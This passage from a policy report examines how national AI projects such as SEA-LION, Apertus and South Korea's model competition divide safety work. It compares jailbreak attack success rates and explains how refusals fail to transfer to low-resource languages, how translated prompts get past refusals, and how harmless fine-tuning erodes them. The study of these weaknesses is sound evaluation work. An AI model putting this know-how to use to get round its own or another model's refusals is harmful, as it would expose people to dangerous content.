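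*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), published in September, reports that the team first trained Nemotron further on Southeast Asian languages, reasoning, computer code and translations. They used 150 billion tokens (pieces of text) for a 30B model and 33.5 billion for a 120B one. In post-training, the model answered prompts with a much larger Nvidia model as its teacher. At each word, training moved the smaller model towards what the teacher would have been likely to write next. Finally, the team merged the weights of each model with those of a finished Nvidia model of the same size.

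Nvidia therefore influenced SEA-LION's behaviour at the start, during post-training and at the end. If the teacher model refuses a harmful request in Tamil, SEA-LION can learn to refuse it too, without anyone at AI Singapore having to write the refusal. It can also learn to answer harmful requests that the teacher answers.

A teacher model can only demonstrate refusals in response to harmful prompts. The prompts came from AI Singapore's own instruction data, in English and Southeast Asian languages. The description of this data lists instruction-following, conversations and tasks with tools, but no examples written for safety, though the underlying dataset may contain some. Merging may also restore refusals that earlier training had weakened, though the team does not give this as its reason for merging.

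AI Singapore involves native speakers at every stage of building SEA-HELM, and it ran each model eight times to allow for chance. Safety is one of eight categories of results. The new safety task tests whether a model can identify culturally inappropriate prompts and answers, which is useful but different from testing whether it refuses. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures* found that a model may represent a request as harmful and carry it out anyway, so a model could score well on identification and still have a high attack success rate. AI Singapore has also developed a guard model, SEA-Guard.

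The 120B Nemotron model scored 4.98 out of 100 in Burmese on SEA-HELM, and SEA-LION's version scored 31.35. In Tamil, the score rose from 21.83 to 56.35. These large gains help people whom the original model could barely serve, but they also mean that a harmful request in Burmese that once produced nonsense may now get a usable answer. After improving a model this much in a language, a project needs to test refusals again in that language, even if Nvidia tested the original model thoroughly.

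### Companies and groups of countries

Companies lead many of the other projects. South Korea's government chose consortia headed by firms such as SK Telecom and LG, and scores their models in successive rounds. India supports the start-up Sarvam with publicly funded computing power and pays for BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. In Abu Dhabi, a government research institute makes Falcon, while the technology group G42 developed Jais with a local university and an American chip company.

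Two Southeast Asian models began at private companies: Thailand's Typhoon at the banking group SCBX, and Malaysia's ILMU at the conglomerate YTL. Other projects span several countries. A Chilean research centre coordinates Latam-GPT for institutions across Latin America, and Charles University in Prague coordinates OpenEuroLLM for about 20 European organisations.

An organisation chart shows whom a government could hold responsible, but not who wrote the model's refusals. If a company has state backing, its managers can assign people to safety work, and the government can withhold money if they don't. A company without a government mandate answers mainly to customers. A bank has good reason to stop its model from helping fraudsters, but less commercial reason to check it for hatred against a minority that uses few of the bank's services.

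When several countries build a model together, the people who can judge its output in Quechua or Lithuanian may work far from the people who run the final training. Unless the partners agree on who tests each language and who can delay a release, each may assume that another has done the testing.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran HarmBench, a set of harmful requests in English, on several models besides their own, which provides a rough check on whether the type of institution predicts safety. All seven models in the table had public money or a state body behind them. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is safer.

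| Model | Origin | Plain request | Human-written jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | Saudi Arabia | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| EuroLLM 9B | European consortium | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| Salamandra 7B | Spain | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 10.3% | 36.2% |
| Apertus 8B | Switzerland | 16.2% | 39.0% |
| Minerva 7B | Italy | 23.8% | 35.9% |
| Teuken 7B | Germany | 53.3% | 43.7% |

Public funding evidently does not determine the result. EuroLLM and Teuken are both European research projects of similar size, but Teuken answered about 16 times as many plain harmful requests as EuroLLM. The national models were also not consistently worse than those of large companies. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 29.1% of plain requests and 53.5% of jailbreaks, more of each than every other model in the table except Teuken, which answered more plain requests.

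Teuken's jailbreak score was lower than its score for plain requests, perhaps because jailbreaks are often long and complicated and a weaker model can fail to follow them. HarmBench also doesn't measure over-refusal, so some models with low scores may refuse too much. The requests were in English, so the table doesn't measure how well ALLaM refuses in Arabic or Minerva in Italian. Still, it shows that outsiders can compare national models cheaply when the weights are open.

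### How buying or building moves the duty

How a government gets its model matters more than what kind of institution builds it, because the route determines who can change the model's behaviour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* describes two ways to buy, two ways to build and three hybrids, and compares them on cost, control and expertise. These options also divide the safety work differently.

The simplest way for a government to buy AI is to send queries to a company's model over the internet and pay for each one. The company does the safety tuning, runs the filters and watches for abuse. The price covers this work, but the government can't retrain the model if it refuses harmless questions in the national language or answers harmful ones. The government can test the model and complain to the company, or add its own filters. Test results also go out of date, since large providers often replace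 or withdraw a model within a year.

A government can instead pay for a private copy of a commercial model, sometimes on approved servers within the country. The model doesn't change until the government agrees, so test results remain valid for longer, and sensitive data stays under the government's control. But if the vendor can't see the queries, it can't detect misuse, so that job falls to the agency running the copy.

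In one hybrid arrangement, the agency licenses a commercial base model and fine-tunes it on local data. The vendor can then say that it tested the original model and isn't responsible for the agency's changes, while the agency may assume that the vendor's safety training is still effective. The two have to agree in the contract who tests the fine-tuned model.

In another hybrid, an agency leaves the model unchanged and has it answer from a collection of government documents. The vendor still handles refusals, but the agency is responsible for whether the documents are right and whether the answers follow them. *Buy versus Build an LLM* describes how SkillsFuture Singapore, a government agency, uses this method to analyse 30,000 customer cases every quarter. The paper suggests that this may be safer than building a system without enough data or expertise. It cites New York City's home-built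 legal chatbot, which cost over $600,000. The city shut it down after it gave unreliable advice, a problem that training a model to refuse dangerous requests would not have prevented.

A government may also partner with a technology company. France and Germany, for instance, have an agreement with the French AI developer Mistral and the German software company SAP to supply systems for public administration. European data centres host the systems, and a board of European nationals oversees them. This gives the governments more control over data and ownership, but it does not by itself make anyone responsible for checking how the model answers a harmful question in Breton or Sorbian.

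A national project that builds its model from scratch has to make every safety decision itself, as the first Apertus project did. Few governments can afford to do this. Training Apertus 70B took about 6 million chip-hours. Adapting Llama to make SEA-LION's 70B model took about 76,000, roughly one-eightieth as many, though on somewhat different chips.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* describes adapting an open model as "far more cost-efficient" than starting from scratch, while still leaving the government in control of the finished weights. SEA-LION's history supports this. Its developers abandoned full pretraining after the first version because leading models were growing quickly and the team had limited text it could legally use. For most countries this is sensible advice, on safety as well as cost. A good base model already has refusals that a small team would struggle to write, and people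 who don't have to pretrain can spend their time on the national language.

The saving brings a new uncertainty, however, because the maker of the base model tested it before anyone changed it, and usually in other languages. The maker has no duty to test every adaptation and may not know that one exists. The national project is the first organisation able to test the adapted model in the new language, so it should take responsibility for that testing. *Buy versus Build an LLM* notes that this work takes time and staff. The paper lists safety tuning among the ways to adapt an open model and recommends that agencies try to break their models before deployment. For riskier uses, it also recommends stricter alignment, human oversight and outside audits.

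Whoever deploys an open model also shares the safety work, and some deployers are very small. *Apertus 1.5*, EPFL's announcement of the new version (Anchisi and Rietz-Pankoke, 2026), mentions a translation service for government documents in the canton of Ticino and a Basel news site, Bajour, that runs Apertus on its own machines. Jailbreaks pose little risk to either, because the users are its own employees. Another version of the announcement (Rietz-Pankoke, Russo and Anchisi, 2026) introduces a service at CSCS that lets Swiss academics build their own applications on Apertus. CSCS, one of the model's makers, runs the model for this service and could put a shared guard model in front of it.

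A small charity that used Apertus for a public advice line would be in a harder position. The developers of the first version warned against deploying it without additional testing and relied on the operator's filters to stop jailbreaks, though the charity might reasonably assume that a model from two leading universities was safe to use. The project had promised only one kind of output filter, for personal data, and the model card for the first version, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, says that none was available yet and advises users to keep checking. If the charity lacks the staff to build the filters that the developers expect it to have, nobody builds them.

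The table sets out who did which part for the Swiss and Singaporean models.

| Task | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied the starting model | Nobody; the team trained from scratch | The Apertus team | Nvidia |
| Supplied prompts or examples for safety | Mainly American organisations; 226 Charter examples from the team | Gretel, for the Charter stage | No safety-specific set described |
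| Guided or judged answers in training | Skywork and Qwen models | A Qwen model, in the Charter stage of the 8B version | A larger Nvidia model |
| Tested for safety | The Apertus team, with five benchmarks and manual tests | The Apertus team's benchmarks, plus manual tests in nine areas | AI Singapore, on its own benchmark |
| Chose what to release | The Apertus team | The Apertus team | AI Singapore |

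## How much of the effort goes to safety rather than capability?

National projects rarely publish a safety budget or a count of safety staff. Facebook's lopsided spending on classifiers became public only because Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents, and nobody has done the same for a sovereign model. Outsiders have to rely on contributor lists, test results, dataset sizes and other information that projects publish for other reasons. South Korea provides better evidence because its government makes teams compete for support and has announced the scoring criteria.

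### What budgets, staff lists and reports leave out

Governments tend to describe their support by what it buys. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT planned to spend about 10 billion won on datasets for all its teams to share and to provide broadcast video worth another 20 billion, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs* reports that each team also got 2.8 billion won to build its own specialised datasets. Chips are the biggest item. In 안's *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (2026), an official estimates that six months' rental for the latest stage will cost about 40 billion won (some $30 million) per team.

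A team could use any of this support for safety, and the accounts would not show it. People are harder to get from the scheme than chips. Of the first five teams, only Upstage, a start-up, applied for the talent support, so the others presumably paid annotators and red-teamers from their own funds or the data money.

Staff lists are also a poor measure of safety effort. The Apertus team's list has no heading for safety, but someone tested the models for weapons advice, most likely people listed under post-training or evaluation who spent the rest of their time on capability. A project could also appoint a head of safety who has no staff.

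Test suites show what a team chose to measure, not how it divided its effort. Safety is one of eight categories in AI Singapore's SEA-HELM, but AI Singapore doesn't necessarily spend an eighth of its time on safety. Running another team's English benchmark takes far less work than writing one in Khmer, though each counts as one test.

Page counts are also a misleading measure of safety effort. People were using SEA-LION v4 before AI Singapore had published a technical report, so a page count at that point would have been zero for safety and everything else. The Apertus safety chapter is longer because the team explained in some detail why it chose not to train its model to resist jailbreaks.

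### Counting training examples

About 58,000 of the roughly 4.18 million examples in Apertus's first round of supervised fine-tuning, or 1.4%, came from the three sources most clearly concerned with safety: Nvidia's chat and safety collection, CoCoNot and the Swiss AI Charter. The true share could be lower, because the Nvidia collection includes ordinary chat, or higher, because other collections may contain some refusals. The figure for Apertus 1.5 was about 0.4%.

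AI Singapore trained its Llama-based 70B version of SEA-LION on about 12.3 million English instruction pairs and 4.5 million in Southeast Asian languages, so nearly three-quarters of the examples were in English. These totals do not separate safety examples from the rest.

The share also depends on which stage one counts. In Apertus's preference training, the controversial prompts that Qwen scored against the Charter made up 16% of the total, though many of these were about politics or values rather than crime or weapons. The share looks smaller in fine-tuning, where Romansh got about 200 times as many examples as the Charter.

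A small share may also be enough. The Apertus 1.5 team saw no measurable gain from adding prompts to its short final safety stage. The number of identifiable safety examples in fine-tuning fell by more than two-thirds between the two versions of Apertus, yet the 8B model became much harder to attack with plain translated prompts. Other parts of the training had also changed, and over-refusal rose. Still, a low count of safety examples is very weak evidence about how safe a model is, though it is a reason to test the model.

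### What South Korea gave marks for

Scoring rules are better evidence of priorities, because they show what the sponsor asked for and what a team stood to lose. South Korea launched its competition in June 2025 with a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Fifteen consortia applied. The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development* lists the selection criteria as performance, openness and impact on the wider industry. The ministry picked five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research.

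It marked their first models in January 2026, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for a panel of experts and 25 for users. Digital Today breaks down the 40 benchmark points:

- 20 points for 13 well-known international tests, in areas such as mathematics, reasoning, following instructions and working as an agent
- 10 points for five tests that compared each team's model with a foreign one it had chosen as its target
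- 10 points for a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body

The NIA test covered safety along with mathematics, knowledge, long texts and reliability. NIA worked with the country's AI Safety Institute on the safety and reliability parts. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* lists much the same subjects, but neither account gives their weights. Safety was therefore worth less than 10 benchmark points out of 100, though outsiders can't tell how much less.

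Ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs and judged strategy and technology, results and plans, and the likely benefit to the rest of the economy. Safety was not one of these headings, although an expert could have given credit for it under any of them. The users were 49 people with professional experience of AI, including heads of start-ups, who tried websites built on the models and rated their usefulness and running costs. LG won with 90.2 points.

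### A minimum for originality

The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two. NC AI had scored too low. Naver Cloud had scored well enough to stay, but the ministry ruled that its model was not original.

The dispute concerned Naver's encoders, the components that turn video and sound into a form a language model can process. Naver had used open-source encoders with their original weights. The ministry allowed open-source designs but wanted each team to reset the weights and retrain them on its own data. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part was minor. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the explanation came too late to count because the evaluation had already begun, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026).

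Officials said they had considered originality from technical, policy and ethical perspectives. They used "ethical" to mean obeying software licences and disclosing what a team had borrowed, and "policy" to mean keeping control of the model if a foreign supplier tried to interfere.

The ministry could thus enforce a requirement it considered essential by setting a minimum score that high marks elsewhere could not offset. The criteria it announced set no such minimum for safety, so in principle a team could have failed every safety question and still advanced because of its mathematics score. The originality rule also gave the teams more safety work, since a model trained from scratch has no refusal behavior carried over from an earlier model.

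### The second stage

Motif Technologies, a start-up, took the vacant place, and the ministry changed the benchmarks. It gave 25 of the 40 points to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), which a private company in San Francisco compiles, and the other 15 to NIA. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* (서, 2026) lists the nine tests in the index, which cover office tasks, banking, coding, science, factual knowledge and long documents. None measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. The closest to a safety test measures how often a model makes up facts. *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (이, 2026) points out that the index is also only in English.

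*Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) lists eight areas in NIA's test, including safety and "social safety". A ministry release a week earlier had listed only seven, without social safety, according to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026). The eight areas can't have counted equally, because Upstage had the highest raw total, 732.4 against SK Telecom's 728.7, but SK Telecom received more points for the test. With equal weights, the two safety areas would have been worth 3.75 points together.

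The experts did give some credit for safety this time, though how much is unclear. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the ministry said LG's model was highly rated for reliability and risk management. Park (2026), in *Three-Way Race for the Top Spot*, notes that the panel's published comments also mentioned safety and trust frameworks. Park counts these as business strategy, along with links to web portals and industrial trials, and complains that the panel was judging companies more than models. A "framework" may be a real testing programme or a well-written plan, and the experts worked mainly from documents the teams submitted.

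These are the full scores, which the ministry released on 27 August 2026:

| Team | AAII (25) | NIA test (15) | Experts (35) | Professional users (15) | Public (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

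Only the NIA column includes a safety test, and the best and worst teams in that column were 0.7 points apart. LG did relatively well on safety but still came third in the column. The ministry eliminated Motif, which would still have been eliminated with full marks from NIA, since the extra 2.3 points would have brought it only to 68.1. If Motif had matched SK Telecom's scores from users, it would have come first.

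Motif had the highest index score, at 47 against 37, 35 and 31, and the ministry published the table only after Motif objected. The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* reports that Motif asked why its 16-point index lead over LG had shrunk to about four, what the experts' reasons were, and whether users had known which company made each model. Motif said it did not want to overturn the result. The ministry answered that the teams had agreed to the criteria in advance.

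The gap shrank mostly because a 100-point index counted for 25 points. 이 still defends this, arguing that nobody knows what a 16-point gap on the index means in practice. The complaint about brand names is harder to dismiss. Users rated Motif's model much lower than the others, and well-known names may have helped its rivals.

### What a sensible team would work on

If the next stage were six months away and had the same rules, a team that wanted to win would put its best people on coding and agent tasks, which make up 58% of the index, and on the website that users would try. The four teams averaged about 13 out of 15 on the NIA test, so a typical team could gain only about two more points there, across all eight areas. On the index, they averaged 9.5 out of 25. Every four points on the index's own scale were worth one competition point, so climbing from LG's score to Motif's would add about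 four competition points.

A developer aiming only to score well would do just enough safety work to avoid an embarrassing NIA result. It might even have a reason to make the model less cautious. The 49 professionals and 185 members of the public who rated each model from 1 to 5 would probably mark it down for refusing a harmless question, but few of them are likely to have tested it with a harmful request, such as asking for a forged certificate.

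Companies were already selling help with the index. AfterQuery, an American data firm, approached the teams around July 2026 and suggested its data and methods could raise particular benchmark scores, according to industry accounts in 서 (2026), *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*. Motif acknowledged buying data related to the index but denied training its model just to score well on it. The index's publisher found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, although people in the industry told 서 that the publisher sees only a model's answers and can't inspect its training. 이 thinks the incentive matters more than any one company's intentions, because teams will aim at an index once it counts towards their evaluation. In 이's view, if the index alone had decided the winner, public money would have gone into moving up a foreign leaderboard.

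Safety marks would encourage the same behaviour, so they would have to cover over-refusal too. *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points* (Kim, 2026) describes NIA's evaluation as confidential, which makes it harder to train on the questions but also means the public can't tell what the safety part contains.

The competitors also help set the rules. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*, reports that the ministry revises its goals every six months and settles the criteria with the teams each time. Consultation prevents unwelcome surprises, but no team has much reason to ask for a test that would add to its work without benefiting it. The short cycle makes the problem worse because safety tuning comes near the end of each round.

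None of this proves that the teams neglected safety. Companies have customers and reputations to protect, and LG seems to have done more than the marks required. *Safety Evaluation on KGC-SAFETY (test)*, a page on Wizwand that collects benchmark results, lists LG's K-EXAONE at 96.1 on a test that includes Korean sensitivities, compared with 58 for the company's earlier and smaller EXAONE 4.0 and 92.5 for an open model from OpenAI. The figures are second-hand, but such a large jump is unlikely to be accidental. Companies can build safe models under these rules, but the rules give little incentive to those that don't already want to.

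### Doubts about the competition

In August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, asked whether rules drawn up a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI was changing every three to six months. By late September the ministry was reportedly reviewing whether to hold the third stage, and Bae responded on Facebook that it would go ahead. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the ministry now expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. A separate programme to build a more powerful "frontier" model is due to start in March, with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in funding.

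The rules are open to change, but most of the debate has been about matters other than safety. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) collected proposals for the third stage from academics and industry, who wanted a wider range of benchmarks, clearer measures of usability, and help for eliminated teams. One professor said a Korean model should suit the country's security needs as well as its language and culture. Nobody quoted in the article asked for more weight on how the models handle harmful requests.

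A smaller competition has similar priorities. In the summer of 2026 the ministry invited bids to build a national model for cybersecurity, with 256 chips for ten months. Money Today (2026) reports that bids get up to 30 points for technical capability and experience, 30 for development goals, and 40 for marketability and impact. Officials may well ask about misuse under one of those headings, but one might have expected it to have one of its own, because a model that is good at finding holes in Korean networks could also find them for an attacker.

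### The case for capability first

A respectable argument for these priorities is that teaching a model better Korean is safety work, even if the budget doesn't label it that way, because a model can't behave safely in a language it misreads. Kim (2026) reports in *Motif Ranks First in 'AA' Category in Dokpamo's Second Evaluation* that during public tests in July 2026, Motif's model garbled a line of the South Korean national anthem and mixed English words into the lyrics, while Upstage's made up a fourth verse. These were among the strongest models in the country, and every Korean schoolchild knows the song. A model that makes such mistakes may also miss a slur disguised as a pun, or refuse to help a worried parent because it misunderstood the question.

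*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures* found that understanding a request does not by itself make a model refuse it. Better language skills can even raise the risk for a while, as SEA-LION's gains in Burmese may have done. A project that delays safety work until its model's language is good enough therefore goes without that work while the risk is growing.

Defenders can also point out that most national models are weak, so someone who wants to write malicious code can already download a stronger foreign one. For technical harms this is largely right, and a small team would waste its time copying all the precautions of a leading American laboratory. The argument is much less convincing for harms that depend on local knowledge. The posts that spread hatred of the Rohingya required fluent Burmese and a sense of which rumours people would believe, not scientific skill. A national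 model may be better at writing such posts than any foreign one, because its makers set out to provide fluency and local knowledge.

The weakness may not last either. Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the index in August 2026, ahead of every other model from outside the United States and China, and Motif has said it is releasing the weights. The new frontier programme is meant to close the remaining gap, and a government with that aim can't also count on its models being too weak to matter.

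A project also risks building a model that nobody uses. If it spends its year on refusals and releases a clumsy model, people will keep using foreign systems, with whatever safety tuning those have in the national language, and the work on refusals will protect no one. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects Korean companies and public bodies to prefer a frontier model if one becomes available.

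Yet the South Korean rules reward teams for getting their models used. The experts praised Upstage for connecting its model to Daum, a large web portal, so that the public could try it, and SK Telecom for supplying an earlier model to the defence sector. These models were reaching users before the competition had a winner. Because the sponsor is pushing adoption, it can't rely on low use to keep people safe.

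The known cases suggest that teams often give up little capability for safety. Krasnodębska and colleagues' refusal training did not reduce general knowledge, and the 70B Apertus model lost some mathematical ability only because of mismatched settings. Small projects mostly lack the staff time to find such faults before release.

Working on capability before safety is sensible and to some extent unavoidable, because a model has to be able to follow instructions before anyone can teach it which ones to refuse. But that order is a poor reason to release the model before the safety work is done, especially if its weights are open and cannot be recalled.

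## Can a project rely on the safety training of the model it builds on?

A team can skip much of the safety work by adapting a base model that already refuses harmful requests, but only if the refusals work in the new language and survive whatever training the team adds. Refusals learned mostly from English examples often work less well in other languages, a problem researchers call poor cross-lingual transfer. Further training can also weaken refusals in every language, including English, even when all the new text is harmless.

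A user who gets a harmful answer in Thai can't tell which of these went wrong, but the project can find out by giving the same harmful requests to the original and adapted models in both English and Thai. If the original model refuses in English but complies in Thai, its refusals did not transfer. If the adapted model complies in English where the original refused, the adaptation weakened the refusals. Published tests often cover only some of these four combinations of model and language, so a failure rate means little unless the reader knows which ones were tested.

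### Why refusals transfer unevenly

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers selected from about 1,500. The most common explanation in those papers for weak safety is that safety training mainly helps in languages the model saw a lot of during pretraining. If a model represents Hausa poorly, safety training does little for its behavior in Hausa. Tokenizers make this worse by breaking words in less common scripts into many small fragments. The review doesn't estimate how much each factor contributes, and it covers only studies published in English.

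In 2023, according to Lemofouet and colleagues, researchers got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time by translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages, against less than 15% for high-resource ones. Later tests of leading models found smaller gaps. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested GPT-4o with plain harmful requests in ten languages. The model gave unsafe answers to 4% in English, 5.5% in Swahili and 8% in Bengali, the highest rate of the ten. A jailbreak raised the rate to 61% in English and 62% in Swahili, so English was barely safer. The prompts differed from those used in 2023, so comparing the two results doesn't give a precise measure of progress.

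National projects can't adapt GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released its weights. They mostly use smaller open models, in which safety training seems to transfer much less well across languages. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied models with 7 to 8 billion weights in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They examined the models' internal activity because automatic judges are unreliable in these languages.

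When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. They treated the difference, *e*, as the English refusal direction. They then calculated the same kind of difference, *t*, for each African language. The share of the English signal that a language retains is:

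(*e* · *t*) / (*e* · *e*)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. At 100%, harmful prompts in Hausa would shift the model's internal state along the English direction as far as harmful English prompts do. At zero they would not shift it along that direction at all, and a negative share means a shift the opposite way. These are the shares for directly translated prompts, measured at the models' sixteenth layer:

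| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Swahili in Llama was the only combination that retained more than a tenth of the English signal, and the result for Swahili in Mistral was negative. A project therefore can't predict transfer from the language alone and has to test the model it plans to use.

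A low share could mean that the model detects the harm without connecting it to a refusal, as *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures* found, or that it does not understand the prompt. Oppong and colleagues saw signs of both. Mistral answered a harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili, so understanding was not the problem there. But other outputs repeated the prompt, drifted into the wrong language or, in Amharic, broke down into corrupted script. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not alter the refusal direction to see whether the answers changed. The paper also shares seven authors with the review, so it does not independently confirm the review's findings.

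Wang and colleagues, whose work the review includes, found a refusal direction shared by many "safety-aligned languages", meaning those in which the model has learned to refuse. This is consistent with the African results, because a direction shared by languages where refusals already work is weak evidence about Twi, where they mostly fail.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) explains mathematically why shared machinery isn't enough. Training changes a model's weights in small steps. For any set of examples, the gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error fastest, so each step goes the opposite way. Suppose that *g*(English) is the gradient for English safety examples, *g*(Thai) is the gradient for Thai ones, and η is the size of a step. To a first approximation, one step of English safety training changes the model's error on Thai safety examples by:

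−η × (*g*(English) · *g*(Thai))

If the English and Thai gradients point in similar directions, English safety training also reduces the error in Thai, and Thai speakers benefit. If the gradients are unrelated, English training has little effect in Thai. The two languages may use many of the same parts of the network for safety, but transfer also requires that those parts contribute to refusals in Thai and that English training changes them in a helpful direction. Adding Thai safety examples helps more directly, because training then also reduces the Thai error itself.

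### Korean, where the attack decides the result

Some models are safer in another language than in English, at least in some tests. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a project of the data company Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, tested 14 models on 1,235 tasks concerning weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. For each task, experts wrote up to seven yes-or-no questions about the harmful details an answer might contain, and gave more weight to the more dangerous details. Scores ranged from 0 for a refusal to 100 for an answer with every listed detail.

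On tasks not tied to a particular country, 12 of the 14 models had lower (safer) scores in Korean than in English. The average difference was about 10 points. Moving the scenario from American to Korean places and institutions lowered scores by about 4 more points.

The jailbreaks explain part of this. Their writers had refined them in English against American models, and translation may have spoiled the wording that made them work. Lee and colleagues therefore removed the jailbreaks and made the same requests in a sentence or two. The models then complied 9.6% of the time on average. The closed models were still 4.5 percentage points more cautious in Korean. But the five open models from outside Korea, including Llama 4, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3, complied an average of 6 points more often in Korean than in English.

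A project planning to adapt Llama 4 could thus conclude that the model is safer in Korean if it tests with translated jailbreaks, but less safe if it tests with plain requests. Plain requests are the better guide to what ordinary users will get. A determined attacker is also unlikely to rely on a translated English jailbreak when a Korean speaker could write a better one.

Some of the caution in Korean was also indiscriminate. Models refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often. These refusals did not account for all of the caution, since the answers models did give usually contained fewer harmful details in Korean.

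Korean is also a comparatively easy case because it has far more digital text than Twi or Lao. A 6-point gap in Korean is little reason to expect a gap that small in a language with almost no data.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Even if a base model reliably refuses harmful requests in the project's language, it may not do so after adaptation. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless examples could weaken its refusals. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes this as a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill as it learns a new one.

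The formula for transfer also explains this if the gradient for the new training text replaces the one for English safety examples. Learning to predict Thai news articles can move the weights in a direction that makes refusals less likely, whatever the articles are about. Ordinary training measures only how well the model predicts the new text, so it doesn't correct this change. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the loss of safety as "a structural property of fine-tuning itself" rather than a result of bad data.

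*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the problem is forgetting. Existing methods for stopping networks from forgetting earlier tasks also helped to preserve refusals when models were trained on school mathematics, coding, and judging whether a text was positive or negative. However, the models tested were Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, all small and well behind what national projects use today.

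Fine-tuning a model on a new language can also make it less safe. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless data in new and even invented languages, and safety fell. Lemofouet and colleagues, who include this study in their review, conclude that teams adding African languages should recalibrate a model's safety afterwards.

National projects also train their models much more heavily than most of these experiments did. SEA-LION's 150 billion tokens of further training could change the weights far more than a short fine-tuning run on mathematics problems would. But such projects usually do their own post-training afterwards, which can restore refusals or add new ones. The small experiments show that safety behaviour can be lost, but not how much of it a finished national model will have lost.

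The model a project starts from may also have no safety training to lose. Developers of open models often release one version straight after pretraining and another after post-training. A team that starts from the earlier version gets the language skills but none of the refusals, though people may assume it inherited both.

### What Chae and colleagues tested

The most direct evidence on national models comes from experiments by Chae and colleagues on safety and cultural knowledge. To test safety, they chose ten harmful requests, two each on crime, exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They combined each request with 75 ready-made jailbreak templates, for 750 outputs per model, and also tried the ten requests without a jailbreak.

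The main text discusses ten models, but the full safety results cover nine. They omit GPT-4o and South Korea's HyperClovaX, which the cultural tests included, and add a larger Llama model.

| Model | Developer | Harmful answers to 10 plain requests | Attack success with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Meta, US | 1 | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Meta, US | 0 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba, China | 0 | 32.3% |
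| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | SCBX, Thailand | 1 | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | LG, South Korea | 1 | 36.5% |
| Mistral-123B | Mistral, France | 2 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba, China | 0 | 61.5% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | AI Sweden | 5 | 70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral, France | 2 | 73.6% |

The appendix lists all ten requests in English, with no mention of translation, so the experiment can't show how well refusals transfer to Thai or Norwegian. It compares adapted models with their base model in English, which tests whether adaptation weakens the base model's refusals.

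Typhoon gave harmful answers 2.2 times as often as Llama3-8B, and the Nordic model 4.5 times as often. Chae and colleagues describe both as "approximately two to three times higher", which understates the Nordic result. The ranking appears to be the same for the plain requests, where the Nordic model gave five harmful answers, Typhoon gave one and Llama3-8B gave none, but ten requests are too few to support a percentage.

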